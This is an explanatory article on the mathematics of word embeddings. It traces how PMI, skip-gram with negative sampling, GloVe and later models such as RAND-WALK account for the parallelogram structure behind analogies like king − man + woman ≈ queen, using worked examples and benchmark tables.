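# Why word vectors solve analogies by addition and subtraction, and where the explanations fail

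## Words as vectors, and the analogy rule found in 2013

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word in a computer program. A learning algorithm sets the numbers from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A list of 300 numbers, for example, also defines a point in a 300-dimensional space, so two words have a distance between them and a direction from one to the other.

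The best-known program for making such vectors is word2vec, which Google released in 2013. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the basic models. Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) added negative sampling, the training method that most of the later theory concerns. The vectors support a kind of arithmetic. If you subtract the vector for *man* from the vector for *king*, entry by entry, and add the vector for *woman*, the closest word vector to the result is that of *queen*. Similarly, *Madrid* − *Spain* + *France* is closest to *Paris*. Nobody designed the program to do this, and researchers have been trying to explain it since.

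### Counting neighbours

Word2vec is trained on co-occurrences, which are pairs of words that appear within the same short window of text. In the sentence "the old king wore a crown", a window of two words on either side of *king* contains *the*, *old*, *wore* and *a*, which gives four co-occurring pairs. *Crown* is three words away, so it falls outside the window. Sliding the window along a corpus of a billion words produces billions of pairs.

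Raw co-occurrence counts are a poor guide to meaning, because a word like *the* co-occurs with nearly everything. Comparing each count with the count expected by chance corrects for this. If *king* accounts for one word in 1,000 and *crown* for one in 10,000, then random placement would make one pair in ten million *king* with *crown*. If the text has four such pairs in ten million, the co-occurrence ratio M is 4. The general formula is M = P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j)), where P(i,j) is the share of all pairs made up of words i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the shares of the single words.

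Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of this ratio. For *king* and *crown* it is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A pair that co-occurs exactly as often as chance predicts has a PMI of 0, and a pair that co-occurs half as often has a PMI of ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The PMI of a pair that never co-occurs is minus infinity, which causes problems for any method that works on PMI directly. The measure is much older than word2vec. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, trace its use in comparing words to Church and Hanks in 1990.

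### How word2vec sets the vectors

Word2vec learns word vectors without computing a table of PMI values. Its most studied variant, skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), goes through the text pair by pair and learns to distinguish real word-neighbour pairs from random ones.

Each word has a word vector v, used when the word is the target at the centre of the window, and a context vector c, used when it is a neighbour of another target. To score a pair, SGNS takes the dot product v·c (the sum of the products of matching entries) and applies the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. SGNS treats the result as the probability that the pair came from real text. A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, one of 3 gives about 0.95, and one of −3 gives about 0.05.

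Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, suggest a reason for giving each word two vectors. The word *dog* seldom appears close to another *dog*, so the pair should get a low score. If each word had a single vector v, the score would depend on v·v, which can never be negative.

One training example consists of a real pair, say *king* with *crown*, and k random words, say *carburettor* and *Tuesday* if k is 2. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

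E = −ln σ(v_king · c_crown) − Σ ln σ(−v_king · c_n)

where the sum runs over the random words n. The first term shrinks as the real pair's score rises, and the others shrink as the scores of the random pairs fall. Goldberg and Levy show what would happen without the random words. Training could give every word the same vector, make all the dot products large (about 40 is enough in practice), and reach a near-perfect loss with vectors that carry no information at all.

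After each example the program nudges the vectors in the direction that lowers E. Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, works out the steps. Let t be 1 for the real neighbour and 0 for a random word, and let η be the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the nudge. Then

c ← c − η (σ(v·c) − t) v  for the neighbour and for each random word,

v ← v − η Σ (σ(v·c) − t) c  for the target, summed over the same words.

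The bracket is the prediction error. Suppose η is 0.025 and the dot product of *king* with *crown* is 0. The score is then 0.5 and the error is −0.5, so the context vector of *crown* gains 0.0125 times the word vector of *king*, and the word vector of *king* gains 0.0125 times the old context vector of *crown*. For *carburettor*, also at 0, the error is +0.5, so the same multiple is subtracted instead of added. When the dot product for *king* and *crown* reaches 3, the error is about −0.05 and the step is less than a tenth of its former size. Each step changes only k + 2 vectors, one word vector and k + 1 context vectors. Rong compares the process to a set of objects tied together by strings, with neighbours pulling each vector back and forth until the positions settle. The dot products that would minimise the total loss are PMI values minus a constant, and much of the later theory relies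 on this result from 2014.

Several settings shape what the algorithm counts as a neighbour.

- **Random words.** The program draws them in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another comes up only 1,000 times as often. Mikolov and colleagues found k between 5 and 20 useful for small corpora and between 2 and 5 for large ones.
- **Window size.** The software picks a fresh size for each target, anywhere from 1 up to a maximum. With a maximum of five, the adjacent word always counts and the fifth word away counts a fifth of the time.
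- **Frequent words.** The program discards each occurrence of a common word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's frequency and t is a threshold around 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. As Goldberg and Levy point out, this happens before the windows form, so a window reaches further across the original sentence than its nominal size.

Three methods related to SGNS appear often in the literature. Skip-gram with full softmax uses the same two sets of vectors to predict the probability of each possible neighbour, which requires adding up scores over the entire vocabulary. Hierarchical softmax avoids that sum by arranging the words as the leaves of a binary tree and predicting the turns on the way to the neighbour's leaf. It uses a vector for each fork instead of the context vectors. CBOW (continuous bag of words) reverses the task by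 averaging the neighbours' vectors to predict the word in the middle.

Goldberg and Levy state that negative sampling optimises a different objective from the full softmax, one tied to how often a word and a neighbour occur together, not to the probability of the neighbour given the word. A proof about one therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### Eigenvectors and low rank

A vocabulary of 100,000 words has a PMI table with 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns, or ten billion entries. SGNS with 300-entry vectors has only 60 million numbers to adjust, so the vectors cannot reproduce the table exactly. Much of the theory concerns what information from the table they preserve.

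The rank of a table is the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to it. In a simple pattern, as in a multiplication table, each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The dot product of two 300-entry vectors is a sum of 300 such products, so the scores of SGNS always form a table of rank 300 or less. A low-rank approximation is a table of low rank that is close to the original, and the gap between the two is the reconstruction error.

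For a symmetric table, in which the entry for *king* and *crown* equals the entry for *crown* and *king*, the natural patterns are its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that changes only by a scale factor, called the eigenvalue, when multiplied by the table. For example, a table for two words might have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The table is the sum of two patterns, one from each eigenvector. The first contributes 1.5 to every cell, and the second adds 0.5 on the diagonal and subtracts 0.5 elsewhere.

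The best single pattern to keep is the one with the larger eigenvalue. Keeping only that pattern leaves 1.5 in every cell, with an error of 0.5 in each. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem guarantees that no other rank-one table has a smaller total squared error. For a symmetric table of any size, the best rank-d approximation keeps the d eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. For tables that are not symmetric, the singular value decomposition is used instead. SGNS does not minimise squared error, though, so the theorem alone does not determine which approximation it reaches.

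### The parallelogram, from 1973 to 2013

The idea that an analogy has the shape of a parallelogram comes from psychology. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed that people hold concepts in memory as points in a space, and that they answer "A is to B as C is to what?" by looking for the concept nearest to an ideal point, C + B − A. The paper illustrates this with a cube that has a kinship term at each of its eight corners, with *son* at (0,0,0), *daughter* at (0,0,1) and *uncle* at (1,1,0). The ideal point for "Son is to daughter as uncle is to what?" is then (1,1,0) + (0,0,1) − (0,0,0) = (1,1,1), the corner of *aunt*.

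The cube was only an illustration, with coordinates the authors had assigned by hand. For a proper test, they used a map of 30 mammals that the psychologist Nancy Henley had derived from people's ratings of how different the animals were. Its three dimensions were roughly size, ferocity and humanness. Thirty-five students answered 30 questions such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", ranking four possible answers each time. They ranked the animal nearest to the ideal point first 70.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

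In a second experiment, Rumelhart and Abrahamson paired analogies that shared an ideal point to see whether students would choose the same answers for both. Mostly they did, although the overall differences were somewhat larger than chance would explain, and a few problems accounted for much of the excess. A third experiment used analogies to teach students three invented animals. The students then rated how much each differed from the real ones, and their average ratings correlated at 0.90 or better with distances on the map. These are good results for such a simple theory, at least for animals.

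Those positions came from human judgements. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported the same geometry in vectors computed from text alone. Their paper, *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the word vectors inside a recurrent neural network language model, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward at each step. Their test set, usually called the Microsoft or MSR set, has 8,000 questions about grammatical relations, such as singular to plural or present to past tense.

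The difference between two word vectors, such as *king* − *man*, is their offset. If several pairs of words share the same offset they form a linear analogy, and any two of the pairs are opposite sides of a parallelogram. Real vectors satisfy this only roughly, so the test asks for the nearest word. Levy and Goldberg gave the standard procedure its name, 3CosAdd. Given a, b and c, where a is to b as c is to the missing word, it returns

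the word x that maximises cos(x, b − a + c), among all words in the vocabulary except a, b and c.

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it compares directions and ignores lengths. When all the word vectors have length one, as in the original experiments, the rule picks the candidate x with the highest value of cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c), because the length of b − a + c is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking. For *man*, *king* and *woman*, this is the word that best combines similarity to *king* and *woman* with dissimilarity to *man*. A word can win without completing a true parallelogram, and from 2016 critics examined how much excluding the three question words from the candidates contributes to the scores.

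The first word2vec paper brought a larger test, now known as the Google analogy set. Its authors listed word pairs by hand for 14 relations, five semantic (capitals, currencies, family terms and the like) and nine grammatical, and joined the pairs into 8,869 semantic and 10,675 grammatical questions. A list of 68 American cities and their states was enough for about 2,500 of them. An answer counts only if it matches the expected word exactly, so a synonym is an error. The authors then compared four kinds of model, each with 640-entry vectors and the same 320 million words of training text:

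| Model | Google set, semantic | Google set, grammatical | Microsoft set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% | 35% |
| Feed-forward network | 23% | 53% | 47% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% | 61% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% | 56% |

With 1,000-entry vectors trained on six billion words, skip-gram reached 65.6% on the full Google set. These models used hierarchical softmax, so the analogy rule predates negative sampling in word2vec. Published sample answers from a smaller model include some mistakes. Given copper and *Cu* as the example, it returned *plutonium* as the chemical symbol for uranium. Given *Berlusconi* and *Silvio*, it completed *Putin* with *Medvedev*. Both answers are closely related to the query word, but not in the way the example pair is related. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using just one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, as one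 would expect if each offset were a common direction plus considerable noise.

The second paper ran the same test on negative sampling, with 300-entry vectors, a billion words of news and a vocabulary of 692,000. With 15 random words per real pair, SGNS got 61% of the questions right, compared with 47% for hierarchical softmax. Discarding frequent words raised hierarchical softmax to 55% and left SGNS at 61%, while cutting the training time for SGNS from 97 minutes to 36. The choice of algorithm and settings therefore affects the score, sometimes by a lot, but every variant scores far higher than random guessing from hundreds of thousands of words would.

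### Pairs in, parallelograms out

Mikolov and colleagues offered a reason why adding word vectors makes sense. A word's vector determines which neighbours the model predicts around it, and its dot products with the neighbours' vectors behave like logarithms of probabilities. Adding two word vectors therefore multiplies their neighbour probabilities, and the product is large only for neighbours that are likely around both words. Neighbours that suit both *Russian* and *river* should also suit *Volga River*, and the four entries closest to the sum include *Volga River* as well as *Moscow*. This roughly explains sums, but not why the step from *man* to *king* should match the step from *woman* to *queen*.

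We also can't assume that a model built from dot products must produce straight lines. The same paper counters this explanation with the recurrent network, which is highly non-linear but still improves on the analogy questions as its training data grows. Goldberg and Levy derived the SGNS objective step by step, then asked why it produces good word vectors and answered, "Good question. We don't really know."

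The difficulty has kept its shape since. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, call the structure surprising because the training data consist only of pairwise co-occurrences. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, likewise stress that the training objective does not explicitly promote analogies. One can see the mismatch by writing out what an exact parallelogram requires. If *king* − *man* equals *queen* − *woman*, then for the context vector c of every word in the vocabulary

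c·v_king − c·v_man = c·v_queen − c·v_woman.

This condition relates four words to one another across every possible neighbouring word. But each term in the SGNS loss involves only one word vector and one context vector, and training never compares one offset with another.

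## Analogies traced to co-occurrence counts, 2014 to 2015

The SGNS loss treats every word-neighbour pair separately, which makes the loss easy to solve but the analogies puzzling. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg worked out that if training could set each pair's dot product freely, it would equal the pair's PMI minus a constant. The same year, three Stanford researchers proposed a condition on co-occurrence ratios. Together, the two ideas explain the analogies as arithmetic on the logarithms of counts.

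### What SGNS would learn with unlimited dimensions

Take one word w and one context c, and let x be their dot product v·c. Suppose the pair occurs r times in the real text, and the program draws it s times as a random pair. Its total contribution to the loss is

E(x) = −r ln σ(x) − s ln σ(−x).

Raising x shrinks the first term and increases the second. The slope of E is s σ(x) − r (1 − σ(x)), which is zero when

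σ(x) = r/(r + s).

The best score for a pair is therefore the share of its training appearances that come from real text. Because σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) = e^x, this is equivalent to e^x = r/s.

The counts r and s follow from the probabilities. Among N real pairs, r is N·P(w,c). The program draws k random words for each real pair, so if it draws them in proportion to their frequency, s is k·N·P(w)·P(c) on average. N cancels, which leaves

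e^x = P(w,c)/(k·P(w)·P(c)) = M/k,

x = ln M − ln k = PMI(w,c) − ln k.

In the earlier example, *king* and *crown* occurred together four times in ten million pairs, compared with one expected by chance. With k = 5, the program also draws the pair about five times at random. The best score is therefore 4/9, and the best dot product is ln(4/5) ≈ −0.22, which is the PMI of 1.39 minus ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

SGNS never builds a PMI table, but its loss is lowest when the dot product of each word vector and context vector equals the pair's PMI minus ln k. Levy and Goldberg call this implicit matrix factorisation.

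The derivation assumes that each dot product can vary independently of the others. In a real model, changing the vector for *king* changes its dot product with every context at once. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) describes the assumption as requiring vectors with at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, and credits later work by Li and colleagues with relaxing it. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, says an exact solution needs at least as many dimensions as the rank of the table, which is typically the size of the vocabulary, over 100,000. Real vectors have far fewer dimensions. Levy and Goldberg's experiments on English Wikipedia used a vocabulary of 189,533 words and vectors of at most 1,000 dimensions.

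Another problem is that r is 0 for pairs that never occur, so the best score is 0, which no finite dot product can produce. The PMI of such a pair is minus infinity. This matters little for SGNS. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan point out in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015) that a modest negative dot product such as −5 is nearly as good. At −5, each random draw of the pair adds only about 0.007 to the loss.

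The derivation also leaves out the 3/4 power that word2vec applies to word frequencies in its random draws. Including it replaces P(c) in the formula with a smoothed version, which shifts the result by an amount that depends on the context but not on the word.

Levy and Goldberg measured how far real training falls short of the optimum, estimating the loss from ten million sampled pairs. With k = 5, SGNS missed the best possible value by 39% with 100-entry vectors, 36% with 500 and 7% with 1,000. Frequent pairs have larger r and s, so a mistake on one of them adds more to the loss, and the model fits them more closely. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, saw this in vectors trained on Wikipedia, where the gap between the dot product and PMI − ln k was centred near zero and narrowed as pairs became more frequent. The 2014 result doesn't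 determine which low-rank approximation training finds.

### GloVe and the ratio condition

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from the analogies and asked what kind of model would produce them. Their answer was to look at ratios of probabilities. In a corpus of six billion words, they counted how often certain words appear near *ice* and near *steam*:

| Context word | Per million neighbours of *ice* | Per million neighbours of *steam* | Ratio |
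|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 190 | 22 | 8.9 |
| gas | 66 | 780 | 0.085 |
| water | 3,000 | 2,200 | 1.36 |
| fashion | 17 | 18 | 0.96 |

*Water* is by far the most common neighbour of both *ice* and *steam*, but it doesn't help to tell them apart. The ratio of its probability near *ice* to its probability near *steam* is close to 1. This ratio is far above 1 for *solid* and far below 1 for *gas*, so it identifies the contexts that distinguish the two words.

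Pennington and colleagues then looked for vectors that encode these ratios. They required the ratio p(k|i)/p(k|j) to depend only on the difference v_i − v_j and on the context vector c_k, combined through a dot product. They also wanted words and contexts to be interchangeable, which led them to a function that turns differences into ratios. The exponential function does this, since e^(x − y) = e^x/e^y. The result is

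v_i·c_k = ln p(k|i) = ln X_ik − ln X_i,

where X_ik is the number of times k appears near i, and X_i is the total number of neighbours of i. The term ln X_i is the same for every context, so a single learned number b_i, called a bias, can absorb it. Adding a similar bias for each context makes the formula symmetric:

v_i·c_k + b_i + b̃_k = ln X_ik.

GloVe, short for Global Vectors, fits this equation to a table of counts by minimising

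J = Σ f(X_ik) (v_i·c_k + b_i + b̃_k − ln X_ik)².

The weight f(X) is (X/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more. A pair seen once gets a weight of about 0.03, and a pair never seen gets zero, so GloVe skips it and avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Unseen pairs made up 75 to 95% of the table, depending on the corpus and vocabulary.

The biases also connect GloVe to SGNS. Levy and colleagues note that if each bias were fixed at the logarithm of its word's or context's total count, GloVe would fit PMI minus a constant. The match with SGNS is only approximate, because GloVe ignores unseen pairs while SGNS includes them through random sampling. GloVe also learns its biases, so they can take other values.

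This shows how to build a model with meaningful offsets, but it doesn't explain why SGNS has them. Pennington and colleagues built vector differences into the model from the start, reasoning that vector spaces are linear. But their experiments give good evidence that the logarithm matters. As a baseline, they applied singular value decomposition to counts from the same six-billion-word corpus, using only the 10,000 most frequent context words and keeping 300 dimensions. Raw counts got 7.3% of the Google analogies right, square roots of the counts got 42.1%, and logarithms (of the count plus one) got 60.1%. On the same corpus, GloVe got 71.7% and skip-gram 69.1%.

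The argument extends naturally from two words to four. If *man* is to *king* as *woman* is to *queen*, then for every word w in the vocabulary we would expect

p(w|king)/p(w|man) = p(w|queen)/p(w|woman).

This is the ratio condition. Pennington and colleagues wrote out the ratio only for two words. Ethayarajh and colleagues stated the four-word version, attributed it to Pennington and colleagues as a conjecture, and proved that it is equivalent to equal offsets in an idealised SGNS model.

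The proof is short. Since PMI(king, w) = ln p(w|king) − ln p(w), subtracting the PMI of *man* removes the term for w:

PMI(king, w) − PMI(man, w) = ln [p(w|king)/p(w|man)].

*Queen* and *woman* give an expression of the same form. If the ratios match for every w, the row for *king* minus the row for *man* equals the row for *queen* minus the row for *woman* in every column, so the four rows of the PMI table form an exact parallelogram. The constant ln k cancels because it appears in both rows of each subtraction, and the 3/4 power cancels for the same reason.

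Now suppose SGNS reproduces the table exactly. Then for the context vector c of every word,

c·(v_king − v_man − v_queen + v_woman) = 0.

If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector has a dot product of zero with all of them, so the bracket must be zero and the word vectors form a parallelogram too. The argument also works in reverse, so in this idealised setting an exact parallelogram requires the ratio condition.

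The shift makes no difference to exact analogies, but it does not cancel in a plain sum. In *Russian* + *river* ≈ *Volga River*, the left side contains −2 ln k and the right side only −ln k. Allen and Hospedales regard the shift as a harmful by-product of the algorithm, because k is an arbitrary setting unrelated to the words.

### A worked example

Suppose a small corpus gives these co-occurrence ratios M for two contexts, *crown* and *duke*. The logarithms are base 2 to keep the numbers simple, and another base would only rescale them.

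| Word | M with *crown* | M with *duke* | log₂ M with *crown* | log₂ M with *duke* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 8 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| queen | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| man | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| woman | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |

The ratio condition holds for both *crown* and *duke*. *Crown* is as strongly associated with *king* as with *queen*, and as strongly with *man* as with *woman*. *Duke* is four times as strongly associated with *king* as with *queen*, and four times as strongly with *man* as with *woman*.

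With the logarithms, *king* − *man* + *woman* is 3 − 0 + 0 = 3 for *crown* and 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 for *duke*, which matches the row for *queen*. With the raw ratios, the result for *crown* happens to be right (8 − 1 + 1 = 8), but the result for *duke* is 16 − 2 + 1/2 = 14.5 instead of 4.

Adding and subtracting the raw ratios fails because the words are related by multiplication. Being royal multiplies the association with *duke* by 8, and being male or female multiplies it by 2 or 1/2. Getting from *king* to *queen* therefore means dividing 16 by 2 and multiplying by 1/2, which gives 4. Logarithms turn these steps into subtraction and addition. If k is 2, SGNS also subtracts log₂ 2 = 1 from every entry. The rows for *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* become (2, 3), (2, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2), and *king* − *man* + *woman* still gives *queen*.

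### Analogies without a neural network

If the PMI table already contains the parallelograms, analogies should be solvable without training any vectors. Levy and Goldberg tested this in their other 2014 paper, on sparse and explicit word representations. They represented each word by its row in a table of positive PMI (PPMI), in which zero replaces every negative value. Each column stood for a neighbouring word at a particular position, such as *majesty* immediately before the word. Each row had roughly 750,000 entries, nearly all of them zero, and half the words had 415 or fewer non-zero entries. For comparison, they trained 600-entry SGNS vectors on the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia.

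With 3CosAdd, the sparse vectors solved 45% of the Google questions and 29% of the Microsoft ones, while SGNS solved 63% and 54%. The sparse vectors did worse, but 45% is far too high to be due to chance in a vocabulary of nearly 190,000 words.

Some of the gap came from the test rule. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", both kinds of vector returned *Mosul*, a large Iraqi city. 3CosAdd sums three similarity terms, and the similarity to *Baghdad* was much larger than the others. In the sparse vectors, *Mosul* had a cosine of 0.244 with *Baghdad*, and *Iraq* had 0.206. *Iraq*, also a country, was more similar to *England* than *Mosul* was, but the difference (0.049 to 0.031) was too small to offset *Mosul*'s lead.

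Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed multiplying the similarities instead of adding them. Their rule, 3CosMul, returns the word x that maximises

cos(x, b)·cos(x, c)/(cos(x, a) + 0.001),

where a, b and c are the three question words in the usual order, and the small constant prevents division by zero. For SGNS vectors, which can have negative cosines, they first rescaled each cosine to lie between 0 and 1. *Iraq* now beats *Mosul* by 0.259 to 0.236 in the sparse vectors, because being 1.6 times as similar to *England* counts for more than being slightly less similar to *Baghdad*. The sparse vectors rose to 68% on the Google set and 57% on the Microsoft set, compared with 67% and 59% for SGNS.

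3CosMul does not add and subtract word vectors, so its success supports the parallelogram only indirectly. Levy and Goldberg also tried a rule that uses only the offset, choosing the x for which x − c points most nearly in the direction of b − a. On the Google set, it scored only 15% with SGNS and under 1% with the sparse vectors. Levy and Goldberg suggest that for *man*, *woman* and *king*, this rule tends to find something female but not necessarily royal. It did better on a different test, where the candidates were a short list of already related word pairs. 3CosAdd therefore works in large part because the answer is close to the question words.

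Accuracy also varied enormously between relations. These are some of the results with 3CosMul:

| Relation | SGNS | Sparse PPMI |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Nationality adjectives | 89.4% | 90.6% |
| Comparatives | 86.1% | 77.9% |
| Family (gender) | 76.5% | 60.1% |
| Past tense | 65.8% | 48.9% |
| City and state | 57.0% | 64.7% |
| Opposites | 37.1% | 28.9% |
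| Adjective to adverb | 24.3% | 14.0% |
| Currencies | 14.6% | 10.5% |

Mostly the same relations are easy or difficult for both kinds of vector, as one would expect if the limits came from the counts. Currency analogies may be difficult partly because there is too little data. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a country and its currency co-occur a median of 19 times in Wikipedia, compared with about 3,400 for a well-known country and its capital. With so few examples, the measured ratios are unreliable, and SGNS also fits rare pairs less closely.

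Many of the mistakes were default answers, the same wrong word returned for many questions about one relation. SGNS wrongly returned *Fresno* 82 times in questions about American cities and their states, and the sparse vectors returned *who* 138 times in questions about the past tense. Wrong answers repeated at least ten times within a relation made up 39% of the SGNS errors and 49% of the sparse ones. In questions about verb forms, both kinds of vector returned the right verb in the wrong form over ten times as often as the wrong verb in the right form.

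Levy and Goldberg concluded that SGNS preserves patterns already present in the co-occurrence table rather than discovering new ones. The evidence broadly supports this, although the two methods don't solve exactly the same questions. Both were right on 54% of the questions in the two test sets combined, and each was right on a further 11 to 12% that the other got wrong.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

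In their factorisation paper, Levy and Goldberg tested whether a closer approximation to PMI than SGNS would solve more analogies, and got mixed results. They subtracted ln k from the PMI table and replaced negative values with zero. This table came within 0.0001% of the best possible SGNS loss, far closer than SGNS itself. It did slightly better than SGNS on the Google questions, at 65.5% to 61.9% with the best value of k for each, but much worse on the Microsoft questions, which are all grammatical, at 46.6% to 62.7%.

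One possible reason is the loss of the negative values. In the worked example, the entry for *woman* and *duke* is −1. If it is replaced with zero, *king* − *man* + *woman* gives 4 − 1 + 0 = 3 for *duke* instead of 2, and the four words no longer form a parallelogram. Negative associations are especially informative about grammar. Levy and Goldberg mention that verbs rarely follow words like *the*, and that past-tense verbs rarely follow forms of *be*. Leaving out the negative values barely changes the SGNS loss, but analogies can depend on them.

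Singular value decomposition (SVD) of the same table also did worse than SGNS, scoring at most 56.7% on the Google questions and 44.8% on the Microsoft ones. SVD minimises squared error with equal weight on every cell, whereas SGNS gives more weight to frequent pairs. Levy and Goldberg suspected that this weighting helps with grammar, because the relevant clues are common words such as *the*, *will* and *had*.

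These comparisons had a weakness, which is that word2vec includes many small design choices that the older methods lacked. In 2015, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan applied the same choices to all the methods wherever possible: the variable window, the discarding of frequent words, the subtraction of ln k and the 3/4 power. They trained 672 sets of vectors on Wikipedia, chose the settings on half of each test set, and measured accuracy on the other half. With a window of five words on either side, the results were:

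| Method | Google, 3CosAdd | Google, 3CosMul | Microsoft, 3CosAdd | Microsoft, 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse PPMI | 51.8% | 64.9% | 27.7% | 46.7% |
| SVD of PPMI | 53.2% | 56.9% | 36.9% | 42.4% |
| SGNS | 69.2% | 71.4% | 60.5% | 64.5% |
| GloVe | 70.0% | 71.2% | 54.1% | 59.9% |

Most of the lead over SGNS reported in the original GloVe paper disappeared. GloVe still led by 0.8 points on the Google set with 3CosAdd, but SGNS was better on the Microsoft set. The sparse vectors came within four points of SGNS on the Google set when each method used its best window, but they remained far behind on grammar. Levy and colleagues had reported a result more favourable to the sparse vectors in 2014, which they attributed partly to those vectors recording the positions of neighbouring words when the SGNS vectors did not.

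Individual settings made a large difference. The 3/4 power raised the best sparse score on the Microsoft set from 44.3% to 53.5%. Subtracting ln k with k above 1 raised SGNS's analogy scores by two or three points but lowered SVD's by about 14. On word-similarity tests, no method was consistently best, and SVD often matched or beat SGNS. SGNS and GloVe thus have a clear advantage mostly on analogies, especially grammatical ones.

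3CosMul beat 3CosAdd for every method in this study. Pennington and colleagues had reported that 3CosMul did worse in almost all their experiments, so its advantage may depend on which vectors are used.

### Which algorithms the argument covers

The counting argument applies most directly to SGNS and to methods that work on the PMI table itself. With the full softmax, according to Allen, skip-gram would reach v·c = ln p(c|w). The difference between two rows is still the logarithm of a probability ratio, so the ratio condition produces the same parallelogram. For GloVe, the result is exact if the biases equal the logarithms of the word counts. Otherwise the parallelogram can be off by the same amount in every context. Allen and Hospedales suggest that this freedom in the biases might weaken GloVe's analogies. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) also treats SGNS,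 GloVe and SVD of PMI as a family related to the PMI table.

The derivation does not cover CBOW, which predicts a word from all its neighbours together. Its target is a probability that depends on the whole window, and a table of word pairs cannot hold that information. Yet in the 2015 comparison, with word2vec's recommended settings, CBOW had the best score of any method on the Microsoft set, 55.7% with 3CosAdd compared with 51.4% for SGNS. Hierarchical softmax has no context vectors for words, so the derivation doesn't apply to it either, and the recurrent network fits the derivation even less. Mikolov and colleagues first found the analogies in these models.

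Even for SGNS, the argument explains the parallelogram by assuming that the four words have matching ratios across the entire vocabulary, and it does not explain why they should. Some context words violate this condition. For example, *bee* is much more common near *queen* than near *king*, but not much more common near *woman* than near *man*. Ethayarajh and colleagues observe that the condition was proposed without a theoretical derivation or empirical support. The proof also concerns vectors that reproduce the whole PMI table, and it does not explain why vectors with a few hundred dimensions should keep the parallelograms while losing other information. Even the full table of dot products does not determine the word vectors, because different sets of vectors can produce the same table.

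## Explanations that assumed how word vectors are spread out, 2015 to 2017

Vectors with a few hundred entries reproduce the PMI table rather badly. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, fitted such vectors to PMI values from Wikipedia and got an average error of 17% per entry, with frequent pairs weighted more heavily. Comparing *king* − *man* + *woman* with a candidate answer involves six dot products between different words, each with its own error, and the right answer usually scores only slightly higher than the runner-up. The analogies work even though the errors could easily be larger than that difference.

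Between 2015 and 2017, three groups of researchers tried to explain the analogies with mathematical models of text. Each had to assume something about how the word vectors or the words themselves are distributed.

### A slowly drifting topic

In the model of Arora and colleagues, a text has a topic that drifts a little from one word to the next. A vector t of length one represents the topic, and each word w has a fixed vector v_w. The probability that w comes next is

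p(w|t) = exp(v_w·t)/Z_t,

where Z_t is the sum of exp(v·t) over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The topic vector moves by small random steps and, over a long text, visits all directions equally often. *King* and *crown* co-occur because their vectors point in similar directions, so a topic that favours one also favours the other.

The main assumption is that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, a property called isotropy, though their lengths can differ. Another is that each word has only one vector, whereas SGNS learns both a word vector and a context vector for each word.

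These assumptions lead to a formula for PMI in four steps.

1. Because the word vectors spread evenly, every topic has about the same number of words near it. Z_t is therefore close to a constant Z.
2. Two adjacent words w and u have almost the same topic, so their joint probability is the average of exp((v_w + v_u)·t)/Z² over all topics.
3. In d dimensions, the dot product of a random t with a fixed vector x roughly follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance |x|²/d. The average of its exponential is exp(|x|²/2d). Therefore ln p(w,u) ≈ |v_w + v_u|²/2d − 2 ln Z, and similarly ln p(w) ≈ |v_w|²/2d − ln Z.
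4. Subtracting ln p(w) and ln p(u) from ln p(w,u) cancels the squared lengths and the constants, which leaves

PMI(w,u) ≈ v_w·v_u/d.

This formula holds in low dimensions, whereas the similar one Levy and Goldberg had derived for SGNS required enough dimensions to fit every pair separately. The model also accounts for some features of other algorithms, including CBOW, which the counting argument of 2014 did not cover. Its formula for ln p(w,u) has the same form as GloVe's, with the squared lengths of the vectors in place of the biases. In a simplified version of the model, the best guess at the topic of a window points in the same direction as the average of the window's word vectors, which CBOW uses to predict the missing word.

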